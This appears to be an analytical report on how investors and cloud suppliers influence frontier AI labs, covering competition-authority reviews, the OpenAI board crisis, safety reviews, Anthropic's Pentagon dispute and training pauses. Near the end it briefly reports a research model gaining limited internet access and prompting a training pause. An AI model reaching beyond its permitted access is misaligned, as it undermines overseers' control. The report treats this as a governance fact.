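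Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, describes an analysis that traces about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft could not cut OpenAI off without seriously damaging its own results. OpenAI would struggle to replace $40 billion a year of computing, even though it can now sell its models through other clouds.

Microsoft's heavy dependence on OpenAI makes a threat from Microsoft less believable, but it also gives Microsoft more reason to care how fast OpenAI grows. A training pause that reduced OpenAI's orders would cost Microsoft money, so Microsoft might argue against one. OpenAI would know, however, that Microsoft could not easily replace its largest AI customer.

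Amazon's position with Anthropic is similar but less extreme. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is about 19% of the $578 billion of unfilled orders that Amazon's cloud business had at the end of September. Anthropic also helps Amazon persuade other customers that Trainium can replace Nvidia's chips.

Other suppliers have taken on risks to win or support the labs' business:

- Google has guaranteed up to $44 billion of rent on data centers it doesn't own, as a way to sell TPUs, according to Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*. If the tenants can't pay, Google may have to.
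- Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion of financing for Broadcom equipment that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom is supporting the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the senior loans, so it could lose heavily if Anthropic stopped paying and nobody else wanted the chips.
- Akamai, which runs a computing network, gave Anthropic the right to buy 7.7 million Akamai shares at $111.33 each. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What the Next Billion Costs*, calculates that in the later stages Anthropic earns the right to about 516,000 shares for each extra $1 billion it commits to spend.

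Akamai's deal reverses the usual arrangement, in which Amazon and Google invest in a lab that buys from them. Akamai is offering its own shares to attract a lab's orders. A lab has some bargaining power if suppliers will pay to win its business, even during a chip shortage.

The balance differs from channel to channel.

| Relationship | What the lab would lose in a break | What the other company would lose | Who would probably lose more |
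|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon's compute | Its main cloud provider, with little spare capacity elsewhere | $110 billion of orders and a leading customer for Trainium | Anthropic, while chips are scarce |
| Anthropic and SpaceX's compute | Capacity worth $3.1 billion a month | Revenue worth twice its 2025 total | SpaceX in revenue, Anthropic in capacity |
| Anthropic and its undrawn funding from Amazon and Google | $25 billion, about a tenth of its cash | A chance to buy more shares | Neither would lose much |
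| Anthropic and one cloud marketplace | Part of the roughly 40% of revenue that marketplaces bring in | Fees, and customers who follow Claude elsewhere | Anthropic at first, then less as customers move |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's compute | Computing worth about $40 billion a year | About 11% of its revenue | OpenAI, while chips are scarce |

The leverage in the compute rows depends heavily on the market for chips. During a shortage, Amazon can rent Anthropic's capacity to someone else, but Anthropic can't find the same capacity elsewhere. In a glut, Anthropic could easily find other chips, but it would have little reason to leave because it would still owe Amazon the minimum payments. Amazon would also have a strong incentive to keep Anthropic solvent.

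Having several suppliers helps Anthropic resist demands from any one of them. If only Amazon wanted faster releases, Google would gladly take more of Anthropic's business. This would help much less if all the suppliers wanted faster releases because each earned more when Anthropic grew.

### Levers that don't need shares

Broadcom had leverage before it was a known shareholder. It agreed to provide the $42 billion of notes in March 2026, but Zinner did not name it among Anthropic's investors in October. Its rights to rent and interest come from those earlier contracts, not from the stock it bought at the listing. SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic but still has its 90-day exit.

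If Amazon sold all its shares in Anthropic, Anthropic would still owe Amazon at least $110 billion for computing and sell Claude through Amazon's marketplace. Microsoft also sells Claude, although it owns well below 1% of Anthropic. The funding facilities are harder to separate from ownership because they are mostly promises to buy shares, but a bank that owned no stock could make a loan depend on the same revenue targets or chip deliveries.

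Investing may still have helped the cloud companies win these contracts. Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic stock in the same month that Anthropic promised it $110 billion of business. Without the investment, Anthropic might have placed some of those orders elsewhere or bargained for easier terms. Some of Amazon's leverage may therefore have come from its investment, even if Amazon would keep that leverage after selling the shares.

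Owning shares also gives an investor a reason to limit its use of leverage, but the strength of that reason depends on the type of leverage. For every extra dollar Amazon took from Anthropic in marketplace fees, it would lose about 15 cents through its stake, or 24 cents counting its unconverted notes. Those losses are too small to make a fee increase unprofitable. Cutting off Anthropic's chips would be far more expensive. If the cutoff lowered Anthropic's share price by 10% from the listing level, Amazon would lose about $29 billion on its shares and notes in addition to Anthropic's business, while a supplier with no stake would lose only the business.

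## How competition authorities judged the investors' influence

Competition authorities can demand the emails and internal papers that would show whether an investor applies the pressure its contracts allow. Outsiders rarely see these documents. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined three of these partnerships. It found that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI and that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It did not decide whether Amazon had acquired material influence over Anthropic.

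### The UK test

The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if one company gains some control over another. The lowest level of control that qualifies is material influence, which CMA guidance from December 2025 describes as the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, such as its budget, business plan, senior appointments and major investments. The next level is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy. The CMA doesn't have to show that the investor has used its influence.

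The CMA usually treats more than 25% of the votes as enough for material influence, because a shareholder with that many can block important resolutions in a UK company. Below 25% it looks for other evidence, and it has rarely found material influence below 15%. Google's stake in Anthropic is capped at 14.99%, just under that level, though this may be a coincidence, since Google's shares carry no votes.

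An investor without votes can still have material influence if the other company depends on it. Suppose a lab gets 80% of its chips from one cloud company and can't find enough elsewhere. If the cloud company could threaten to cut off the chips unless the lab dropped a deal with a competitor, it could have material influence. Dependence counts only if it gives the supplier a way to affect the lab's strategic decisions.

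The deal must also pass a size test. When the CMA decided the two Anthropic cases, the target needed more than £70 million of UK turnover, or the two companies together had to account for at least 25% of the UK supply of some product or service. The CMA normally has four months to send a completed deal for an in-depth investigation.

The CMA asks about commercial policy because its job is to protect competition. It would consider whether an investor could shorten a lab's safety tests only if that affected how the lab competes. If an investor can influence a lab's budget and partnerships, it is more plausible that it can also influence model releases, but the CMA did not investigate how release decisions affect safety.

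| Partnership | Decision | Did the investor have material influence? | Why there was no in-depth review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 27, 2024 | Undecided | The deal failed the size test |
| Google and Anthropic | November 19, 2024 | No | Google had not acquired influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 5, 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | The 2019 deal was too old, and Microsoft had not since gained control |

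Press reports often treated these outcomes as the same. LBC's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* and Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) both describe the partnerships as cleared, although the CMA never judged whether either one harmed competition. The CMA did clear Microsoft's hiring of most of the team at Inflection, another AI company. According to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, the CMA decided that it could review that deal but found no competition problem, because Inflection had little business in the UK.

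### Amazon: a question left open

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) examines Amazon's $4 billion investment in convertible notes. Amazon had also obtained the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on "significant business issues", and to raise concerns about them. The published decision redacts what these issues were.

The CMA said that these rights, together with the computing and distribution agreements, could in principle contribute to material influence. Amazon consistently denied having any. The CMA didn't decide whether Amazon had such influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25%.

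The CMA's decision therefore doesn't prove that Amazon is a passive investor. Amazon's spokesperson described the result accurately to LBC, welcoming the regulator's acknowledgment of its own "lack of jurisdiction".

### Google: no material influence

Anthropic's UK turnover was also too small in the Google case, but the CMA did not rule out that the 25% test was met, perhaps because Gemini and Claude were both leading models. It decided the case on influence instead. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) is the only one of the three decisions that directly supports the passive-investment argument.

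Google had no voting rights or board seat at Anthropic, and its notes would convert only into more non-voting shares. Anthropic also said that, to its knowledge, no trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had ever worked at Google.

Google had consultation rights similar to Amazon's, in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, during its Amazon inquiry. It thought the rights alone were unlikely to give Google material influence, partly because other investors with different interests had the same or similar rights. For example, if Google advised Anthropic to favor Google's cloud, another investor could use its own right to argue against that.

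The internal documents were the most useful evidence. They recorded a lot of contact between the companies, mostly technical and about computing and distribution. The CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google on commercial policy, and no contract term that required Google's consent to a course of action.

Anthropic also had other suppliers, sales channels and investors. Amazon was its main cloud provider, which weakened the case that Anthropic depended on Google but strengthens the case that Amazon had influence over it. The Google decision is therefore poor evidence that Amazon lacked influence.

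The decision is also two years old. At the time, Google's publicly reported investment was about $2.6 billion, less than a tenth of today's total, and Anthropic has since made much larger commitments to buy computing power from Google.

### Microsoft: influence without control

The CMA began examining Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him as chief executive. It wanted to know whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control.

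Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019. The admission had little consequence for Microsoft, because the deadline for reviewing the 2019 investment had passed and the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024 it changed its position and described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs, which the CMA didn't name in its published decision.

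The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) examines three sources of influence:

- **Funding.** Microsoft had few formal rights, but its executives were in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers. The CMA saw cases in which Microsoft used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy.
- **Computing.** Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier for years. Its control of computing affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.
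- **Technology rights.** Microsoft had an exclusive license to most of OpenAI's technology. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead.

The last example suggests that Microsoft may have blocked the collaboration, but the CMA doesn't say so in the published text. The other company built its product anyway, using the version of OpenAI's models that any developer can buy.

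There was also good evidence of OpenAI's independence. It raised money from other investors, made a deal with Apple and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, except for the service that sells OpenAI's models to developers. It kept a right of first refusal on the rest.

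The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return to OpenAI. Altman might not have come back without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also put heavy pressure on the board. Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of his dismissal, which is hard to reconcile with control of OpenAI.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control its commercial policy. Joel Bamford, who ran the CMA's merger work, warned that the decision was only about jurisdiction, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

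Critics suspected political pressure. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove said Big Tech had persuaded the prime minister to "defang our competition regulator", as TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports. The CMA announced its decision one day after formally opening the inquiry, although it had been collecting evidence for 15 months. The suspicion is understandable because the government was openly pressing regulators to support growth. But Microsoft's concession on computing six weeks earlier, to which the CMA gave particular weight, may also explain the result.

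That concession and Microsoft's decision to give up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 came while the CMA was investigating, so the inquiry itself may have reduced Microsoft's influence. OpenAI has since become more independent, most recently through the revised contract of April 2026, so the CMA's finding probably overstates Microsoft's influence today.

### The US study of cloud and AI partnerships

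In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to answer questions and hand over documents. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

The staff had to protect business secrets, so they often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a particular term without naming the partnership. Readers therefore can't attribute most of the findings to a specific investor.

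The consultation rights resembled those the CMA had found. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Investors had used these rights to different degrees.

On control, the staff pointed to Microsoft's former observer seat at OpenAI and to a director who had served on both companies' boards for more than three years. That director was Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in 2023. When Microsoft gave up the observer seat, OpenAI said it would meet regularly with its partners and investors, partly to collaborate more closely on "safety and security". Microsoft could therefore still raise safety matters with OpenAI.

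In at least one partnership, an exclusivity term barred the lab from launching a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. If the cloud company needed two weeks to install a finished model, the lab's own customers would have to wait two weeks as well. This gave the cloud company some power to delay a release, but the term, as the staff describe it, did not let the company demand a model that the lab was still testing.

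The information rights went much further than an ordinary shareholder's. Depending on the partnership, cloud companies could see:

- the lab's models and methods for developing them
- revenue and customer numbers, in one case with weekly updates on revenue
- the lab's future needs for chips and data centers

Some partners also placed engineers at each other's companies, and at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. An investor with this access can learn of a lab's plans early and object privately. It can also become a stronger competitor, which was the staff's main concern.

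The staff did not conclude that any investor controlled a lab, that any partnership had harmed competition or that anyone had broken the law. They said measuring the effect on competition would also require evidence from other companies. They listed three areas to watch: access to computing power and skilled staff, the cost to labs of switching clouds, and the cloud companies' access to sensitive information.

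Two of the five commissioners objected to that list. Ferguson voted to publish the study, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he called the list speculation and advised people to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad predictions. He also wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not use control of AI developers to blunt competition from them.

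Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with him and raised a separate concern about whether contracts between cloud companies and labs might include design requirements that restrict what AI products let people say. She offered no evidence that any did, but her concern is close to the question of whether investors can shape a model's behavior.

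Neither commissioner disputed the staff's account of consultation, exclusivity and information rights. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after the vote.

### The attempt to make Google sell

A US court came closer than any regulator to making one of these investors sell its stake. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the Justice Department proposed remedies that included requiring Google to sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, which would have covered Anthropic.

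People were starting to ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google, so a stake in a leading chatbot company could help Google protect its search monopoly. The Justice Department therefore did not need to prove that Google controlled Anthropic.

Anthropic opposed the sale, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage. The argument was reasonable, since a forced seller of a large private stake would probably have to accept a low price, which could make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. By making this argument, Anthropic also admitted that Google's support mattered to its ability to compete. It has needed that support far less since its listing.

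In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped the demand. It said new evidence showed that barring Google from AI investments could have "unintended consequences" in a changing industry. It asked instead that Google notify the government before making future investments in generative AI.

Mehta ruled on the remedies in September 2025. He let Google keep Chrome, barred exclusive distribution deals for its search engine, browser, assistant and Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He did not order Google to sell any Anthropic shares. The Justice Department no longer wanted a sale, so he didn't have to decide whether the stake gave Google influence over Anthropic.

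### Reviews since the larger investments

No competition authority in the US, the UK or the EU appears to have opened a public merger review of the 2026 investments or of Anthropic's listing. The form of the stakes helps explain this. US companies must notify the authorities before many large purchases of voting shares, but purchases of non-voting shares are generally exempt. US authorities can still sue over an exempt purchase if it may substantially reduce competition.

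EU merger rules apply only when an investor gains lasting control, a stricter test than material influence. In 2024, the European Commission decided that Microsoft had not acquired such control over OpenAI. Amazon and Google have even fewer formal rights over Anthropic, so the rules would be unlikely to cover their stakes.

A new review is most likely in the UK. The government raised the turnover threshold to £100 million in 2025, but Anthropic's sales have grown much faster. It sold about $33 billion of services in the first nine months of 2026, and if only 1% of that came from the UK, its UK turnover was about £250 million. A new case based on 2026 sales would therefore probably pass the turnover test that ended the Amazon case.

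The CMA can also treat a series of purchases within two years as if they all happened on the date of the last one. It could therefore combine Amazon's share purchases in April and May 2026 with the notes Amazon converted in November. The four-month limit would then run until about March 2027. A first-stage investigation takes up to 40 working days, so the CMA would normally have to open one by late January.

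The CMA would still have to show that Amazon gained material influence through these deals. If Amazon already had that influence in 2024, the CMA would face the same problem as with Microsoft and could act only on a move to de facto control. Anthropic has several suppliers, so it could also repeat the argument that worked in the Google case. Its minimum commitments to Amazon and to Google are each only 12% to 14% of its total purchase and lease commitments.

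In January 2026 the UK government consulted on replacing the CMA's open-ended list of factors for judging material influence with a closed one, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk expects the CMA to keep wide discretion because the proposal would not remove any existing factors. Dependence on an investor's money or chips could therefore still count.

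## What happened when safety or release decisions were at stake

An investor influenced a lab's decision if the lab would have decided differently without that investor. Suppose a lab plans to test a model until June and its largest investor asks for a release in May. If the lab still releases in June, the investor's request had no influence, however hard it pushed. But if the lab had wanted to test until August and chose June because it expected the investor to complain, the investor influenced the release date before it asked for anything.

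A fair test of an investor's influence is whether the lab would have acted differently with a backer that supplied the same money and chips but had no opinion on how the lab used them. Comparing against a lab without those resources would count Microsoft as having influenced everything OpenAI did, because OpenAI could not have built GPT-4 without Microsoft's money. An investor liking the result isn't enough to show influence either, because investors and labs often want the same thing.

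Far more evidence is public about Microsoft than about the other investors because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft put emails and texts from both companies' executives into the court record. GeekWire, a technology news site that read more than 200 of the documents, cautions that Musk's side selected them to support his case. Microsoft may look more influential than Amazon or Google partly because more of its internal communications are public.

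### OpenAI's board reverses itself

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not consult Microsoft. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The dismissal supported what Altman had told US senators six months earlier, that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI.

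The dispute settled who would supervise OpenAI's releases, although the board was not ruling on a particular model. By Tuesday night Altman was chief executive again. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, notes that two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were no longer on the board.

Microsoft had a lot to lose when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had sent the company's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire. On the Saturday after the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella announced the offer on Sunday night. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their unvested shares would cost about $25 billion, or roughly $32 million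 for each of about 770 employees.

Several other pressures were pushing the board the same way.

| Pressure on the board | When it began | Would it have existed without Microsoft? |
|---|---|---|
| Resignations and threats to resign | Friday, within hours of the dismissal | Yes |
| A pending sale of employees' shares | Before the dismissal | Yes, because other investors were buying |
| Possible lawsuits by venture investors | Reported on Monday | Yes |
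| Jobs for everyone at Microsoft | Prepared on Saturday, public on Sunday night | No |

The staff revolt started before Microsoft offered anything. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of research had resigned by Friday night, and Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees was threatening to follow. The share sale also gave employees a financial reason to revolt. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* said the sale would have valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion and been worth at least $10 million to key employees, but was very unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. Fortune reported that venture investors were considering legal action if Altman did not return.

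Microsoft's offer made it easier for OpenAI's employees to leave. Resigning on Friday meant giving up valuable shares and finding another job, but by Monday employees could expect to keep the same colleagues and be compensated for the lost shares. More than 700 of them signed a letter threatening to leave, which mentioned Microsoft's assurance that it had a place for all of them. Other technology companies were also trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers, but only Microsoft could take the whole staff and already had rights to the technology they were working on.

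Microsoft's job offer probably made the staff's threat to leave more believable and the board's reversal faster. It is much harder to say whether the board would have held out without the offer, since losing even a third of the staff might have been enough to force a reversal. Microsoft's motives were partly defensive. Courthouse News reports that Nadella testified he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. He called hiring them "definitely not my preferred thing".

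Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors is better documented. On the Tuesday, Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Smith by text about possible board members. A version of the texts described by GeekWire gives the names:

- Nadella and Scott rejected Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. She did not join.
- Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He did not join.
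- Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation. She joined later.
- Smith called Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary, "too risky". He joined anyway.

Summers's appointment shows that Microsoft did not have a veto. Greene and Gordon may have dropped out because of Microsoft's objections, but someone else in the negotiation could also have opposed them. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was formally free to do so, but Altman was asking Microsoft whether it could "live with" the proposed board at a time when OpenAI's staff could leave for jobs at Microsoft.

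Nadella said he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the candidates he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Microsoft seems to have wanted stability and protection from its rivals, and the texts contain no request for faster releases or weaker tests. But Microsoft did help replace a board that was willing to dismiss the chief executive without warning. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) reported that Nadella promised governance changes during the crisis, explaining that "surprises are bad".

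### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft also had a formal role in reviewing OpenAI's models. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described to the UK government in 2023. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Staff documented the model's risks, including the results of attempts to make it misbehave, and the board considered these documents. Microsoft reviewed the model separately before putting it into its own products. The companies used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

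In theory, this let an investor make releases safer, because an OpenAI executive who wanted to hurry a release would have to satisfy people from another company.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them or getting the board's approval, according to Madhyamam Online's summary of a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 but later confirmed that it had. In 2023 it had told Semafor only that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models".

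Accounts differ on who at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam Online says Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership, but someone at OpenAI must have known of the plan to advise against it. The nonprofit's directors learned late. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a passage from the New Yorker investigation in which an employee stopped McCauley as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it.

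The India test seems to have done little harm. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot had been hostile to Indian users months before its hostility made headlines in the US. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the test came before the safety board's review but that the model did not pose a huge risk (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, TechCrunch, May 2026). The same article lists the test among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

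This is the clearest known case of an investor affecting when people outside the lab could first use a frontier model. Microsoft already had GPT-4 and the right to build products with it, so it didn't need to persuade OpenAI to release the model. If OpenAI had decided alone and followed its own reported advice, those users would not have had the model in 2022.

A few months later, in February 2023, Microsoft launched its new Bing, built on GPT-4, five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* again describes OpenAI as the more cautious of the two. Microsoft was able to act this way in both cases because of its license, and a shareholder with the same stake but no license could not have done so.

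OpenAI's own executives could also avoid the safety board. According to AI Directory, Murati testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need the board's review. If her account is right, Altman was trying to skip a review in which Microsoft took part, so Microsoft's formal role favored more checking in that case.

### A veto that conflicted with a safety promise

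In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The aim was to avoid a last-minute race in which both labs cut back on testing.

In 2019 Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, put this promise at the top of a list of safety demands for the first Microsoft investment, and Altman accepted the demand. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, according to the New Yorker passages in Mowshowitz's article. Amodei recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this.

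An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 confirms that Microsoft could veto "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure. According to GeekWire, these decisions needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much they had paid in. Microsoft had supplied 85% of the money.

Amodei's figure of 80% seems too high. OpenAI could have stopped competing, shared its safety research or lent its staff without merging with another lab. But a full merger would have needed the consent of an investor with a large commercial interest in keeping OpenAI separate.

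OpenAI never tried to act on the promise, so nobody knows whether Microsoft would have blocked it. The veto mattered in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure and SoftBank's money depended on the restructuring. Microsoft left the negotiations with its 27% stake and a commitment from OpenAI to spend $250 billion on its cloud. It used its veto to improve its commercial terms, and it could have bargained the same way over a merger made for safety reasons.

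### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. It had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the department decided that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept this term. Anthropic refused on February 26. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

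Even if the department had spent the full $200 million in one year, the contract would have been only 1.4% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $14 billion. Anthropic's investors faced a much larger threat. When the deadline passed, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all sell to the military, so a ban that broad could have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The formal order was narrower and covered the use of Claude in Pentagon work.

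The investors reacted in different ways:

- Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the designation.
- Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon.
- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he hoped the two sides would settle but that it would not be the end of the world if they didn't.
- Reuters reported in March, citing unnamed people, that some investors were urging Anthropic to calm the dispute and that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

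The Reuters report is the closest thing to open investor pressure on an Anthropic safety decision. It describes requests to de-escalate, which an investor could make while agreeing with both prohibitions. Anthropic kept the prohibitions and sued, so if Jassy did ask it to accept the Pentagon's terms, he did not persuade it.

Microsoft's brief is weak evidence about the effect of ownership, because its stake in Anthropic was well below 1%. It was a military contractor whose own products used Claude, so it had a direct reason to oppose a sudden ban. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members have included Amazon and Google, later raised the same concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), calling a ruling for the government "troubling" because of the uncertainty for contractors.

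The government had used two legal powers, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process, according to AllMind. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the rulings do not directly contradict each other, because they concern different laws.

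Anthropic won one case in August but remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems. On October 13 it asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

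Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that its investors could not, or would not, make it give up a safety limit to protect their other business. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a limit were expensive. Anthropic lost only 1% of its sales, which did not threaten its survival, and investors still paid two and a half times the February valuation in May.

### Early access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security holes in software that the company did not release it to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of organizations to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers could exploit them. The launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

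Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have received access as owners, as cloud suppliers or as companies whose software needed protecting. The rest of the partner list supports the last explanation. It included Apple and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software, although neither is known to own any of Anthropic. It did not include GIC or Coatue, the investment firms that led Anthropic's February funding round. A program that rewarded shareholders would more likely have included them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run much of the world's computing, so a security program would have made little sense without them.

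Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supplied the clouds through which the other partners could reach the model, so they had to install it first. Early access let them study a competitor's best model before most of their rivals could, which gave them a commercial advantage even if Anthropic chose them for security reasons.

Anthropic restricted the model even though this went against the cloud companies' immediate interest. They earn fees when customers use Claude, and a public release would have brought in more fees. However, Anthropic was also short of computing capacity that spring, and a limited release used fewer chips, so the investors may not have been giving up many sales.

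The government affected the next release far more than any investor is known to have. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later it received an export-control order to cut off all foreign nationals, and it disabled both models for every customer until the government lifted the controls on June 30. Mythos 5 then returned only for what Anthropic, quoted by AllMind, called "a set of US organizations".

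Anthropic disputed the basis for the order but complied. At May's run-rate of $47 billion, its total sales over 18 days would have been about $2.3 billion, so it lost at most roughly that much revenue, and probably much less because its other models kept running. The order easily passes the test for influence because Anthropic would otherwise have kept selling both models, and no investor has a comparable power to switch off Claude everywhere by sending a letter.

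### Pauses and promises to slow down

OpenAI interrupted training twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

The pauses are more informative than their length suggests because of their timing. In September OpenAI was also struggling to raise money, which gave it a strong reason to avoid alarming potential investors. It paused anyway, and no investor is known to have objected.

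Investors had little reason to object to OpenAI's training pauses in August and September. OpenAI kept serving customers while training stopped, and Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was well above the previous year's average in the quarter to September, which included the August pause and most of the September one. An investor might even have welcomed a short pause, because a model that escaped its controls could have harmed OpenAI far more than losing eleven days of research. Only a pause long enough to reduce orders or postpone a major product would show whether Microsoft or SoftBank would resist.

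Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it even if other labs don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic told investors that it plans to use AI to speed up its own AI research and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in the filing.

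A reader could take this as Anthropic telling investors what they want to hear, since a prospectus is meant to sell shares and a promise to stop whenever the models looked dangerous would probably have lowered their price. But securities law punishes companies that hide their intentions, so Anthropic also had a reason to be frank about a possible pause.

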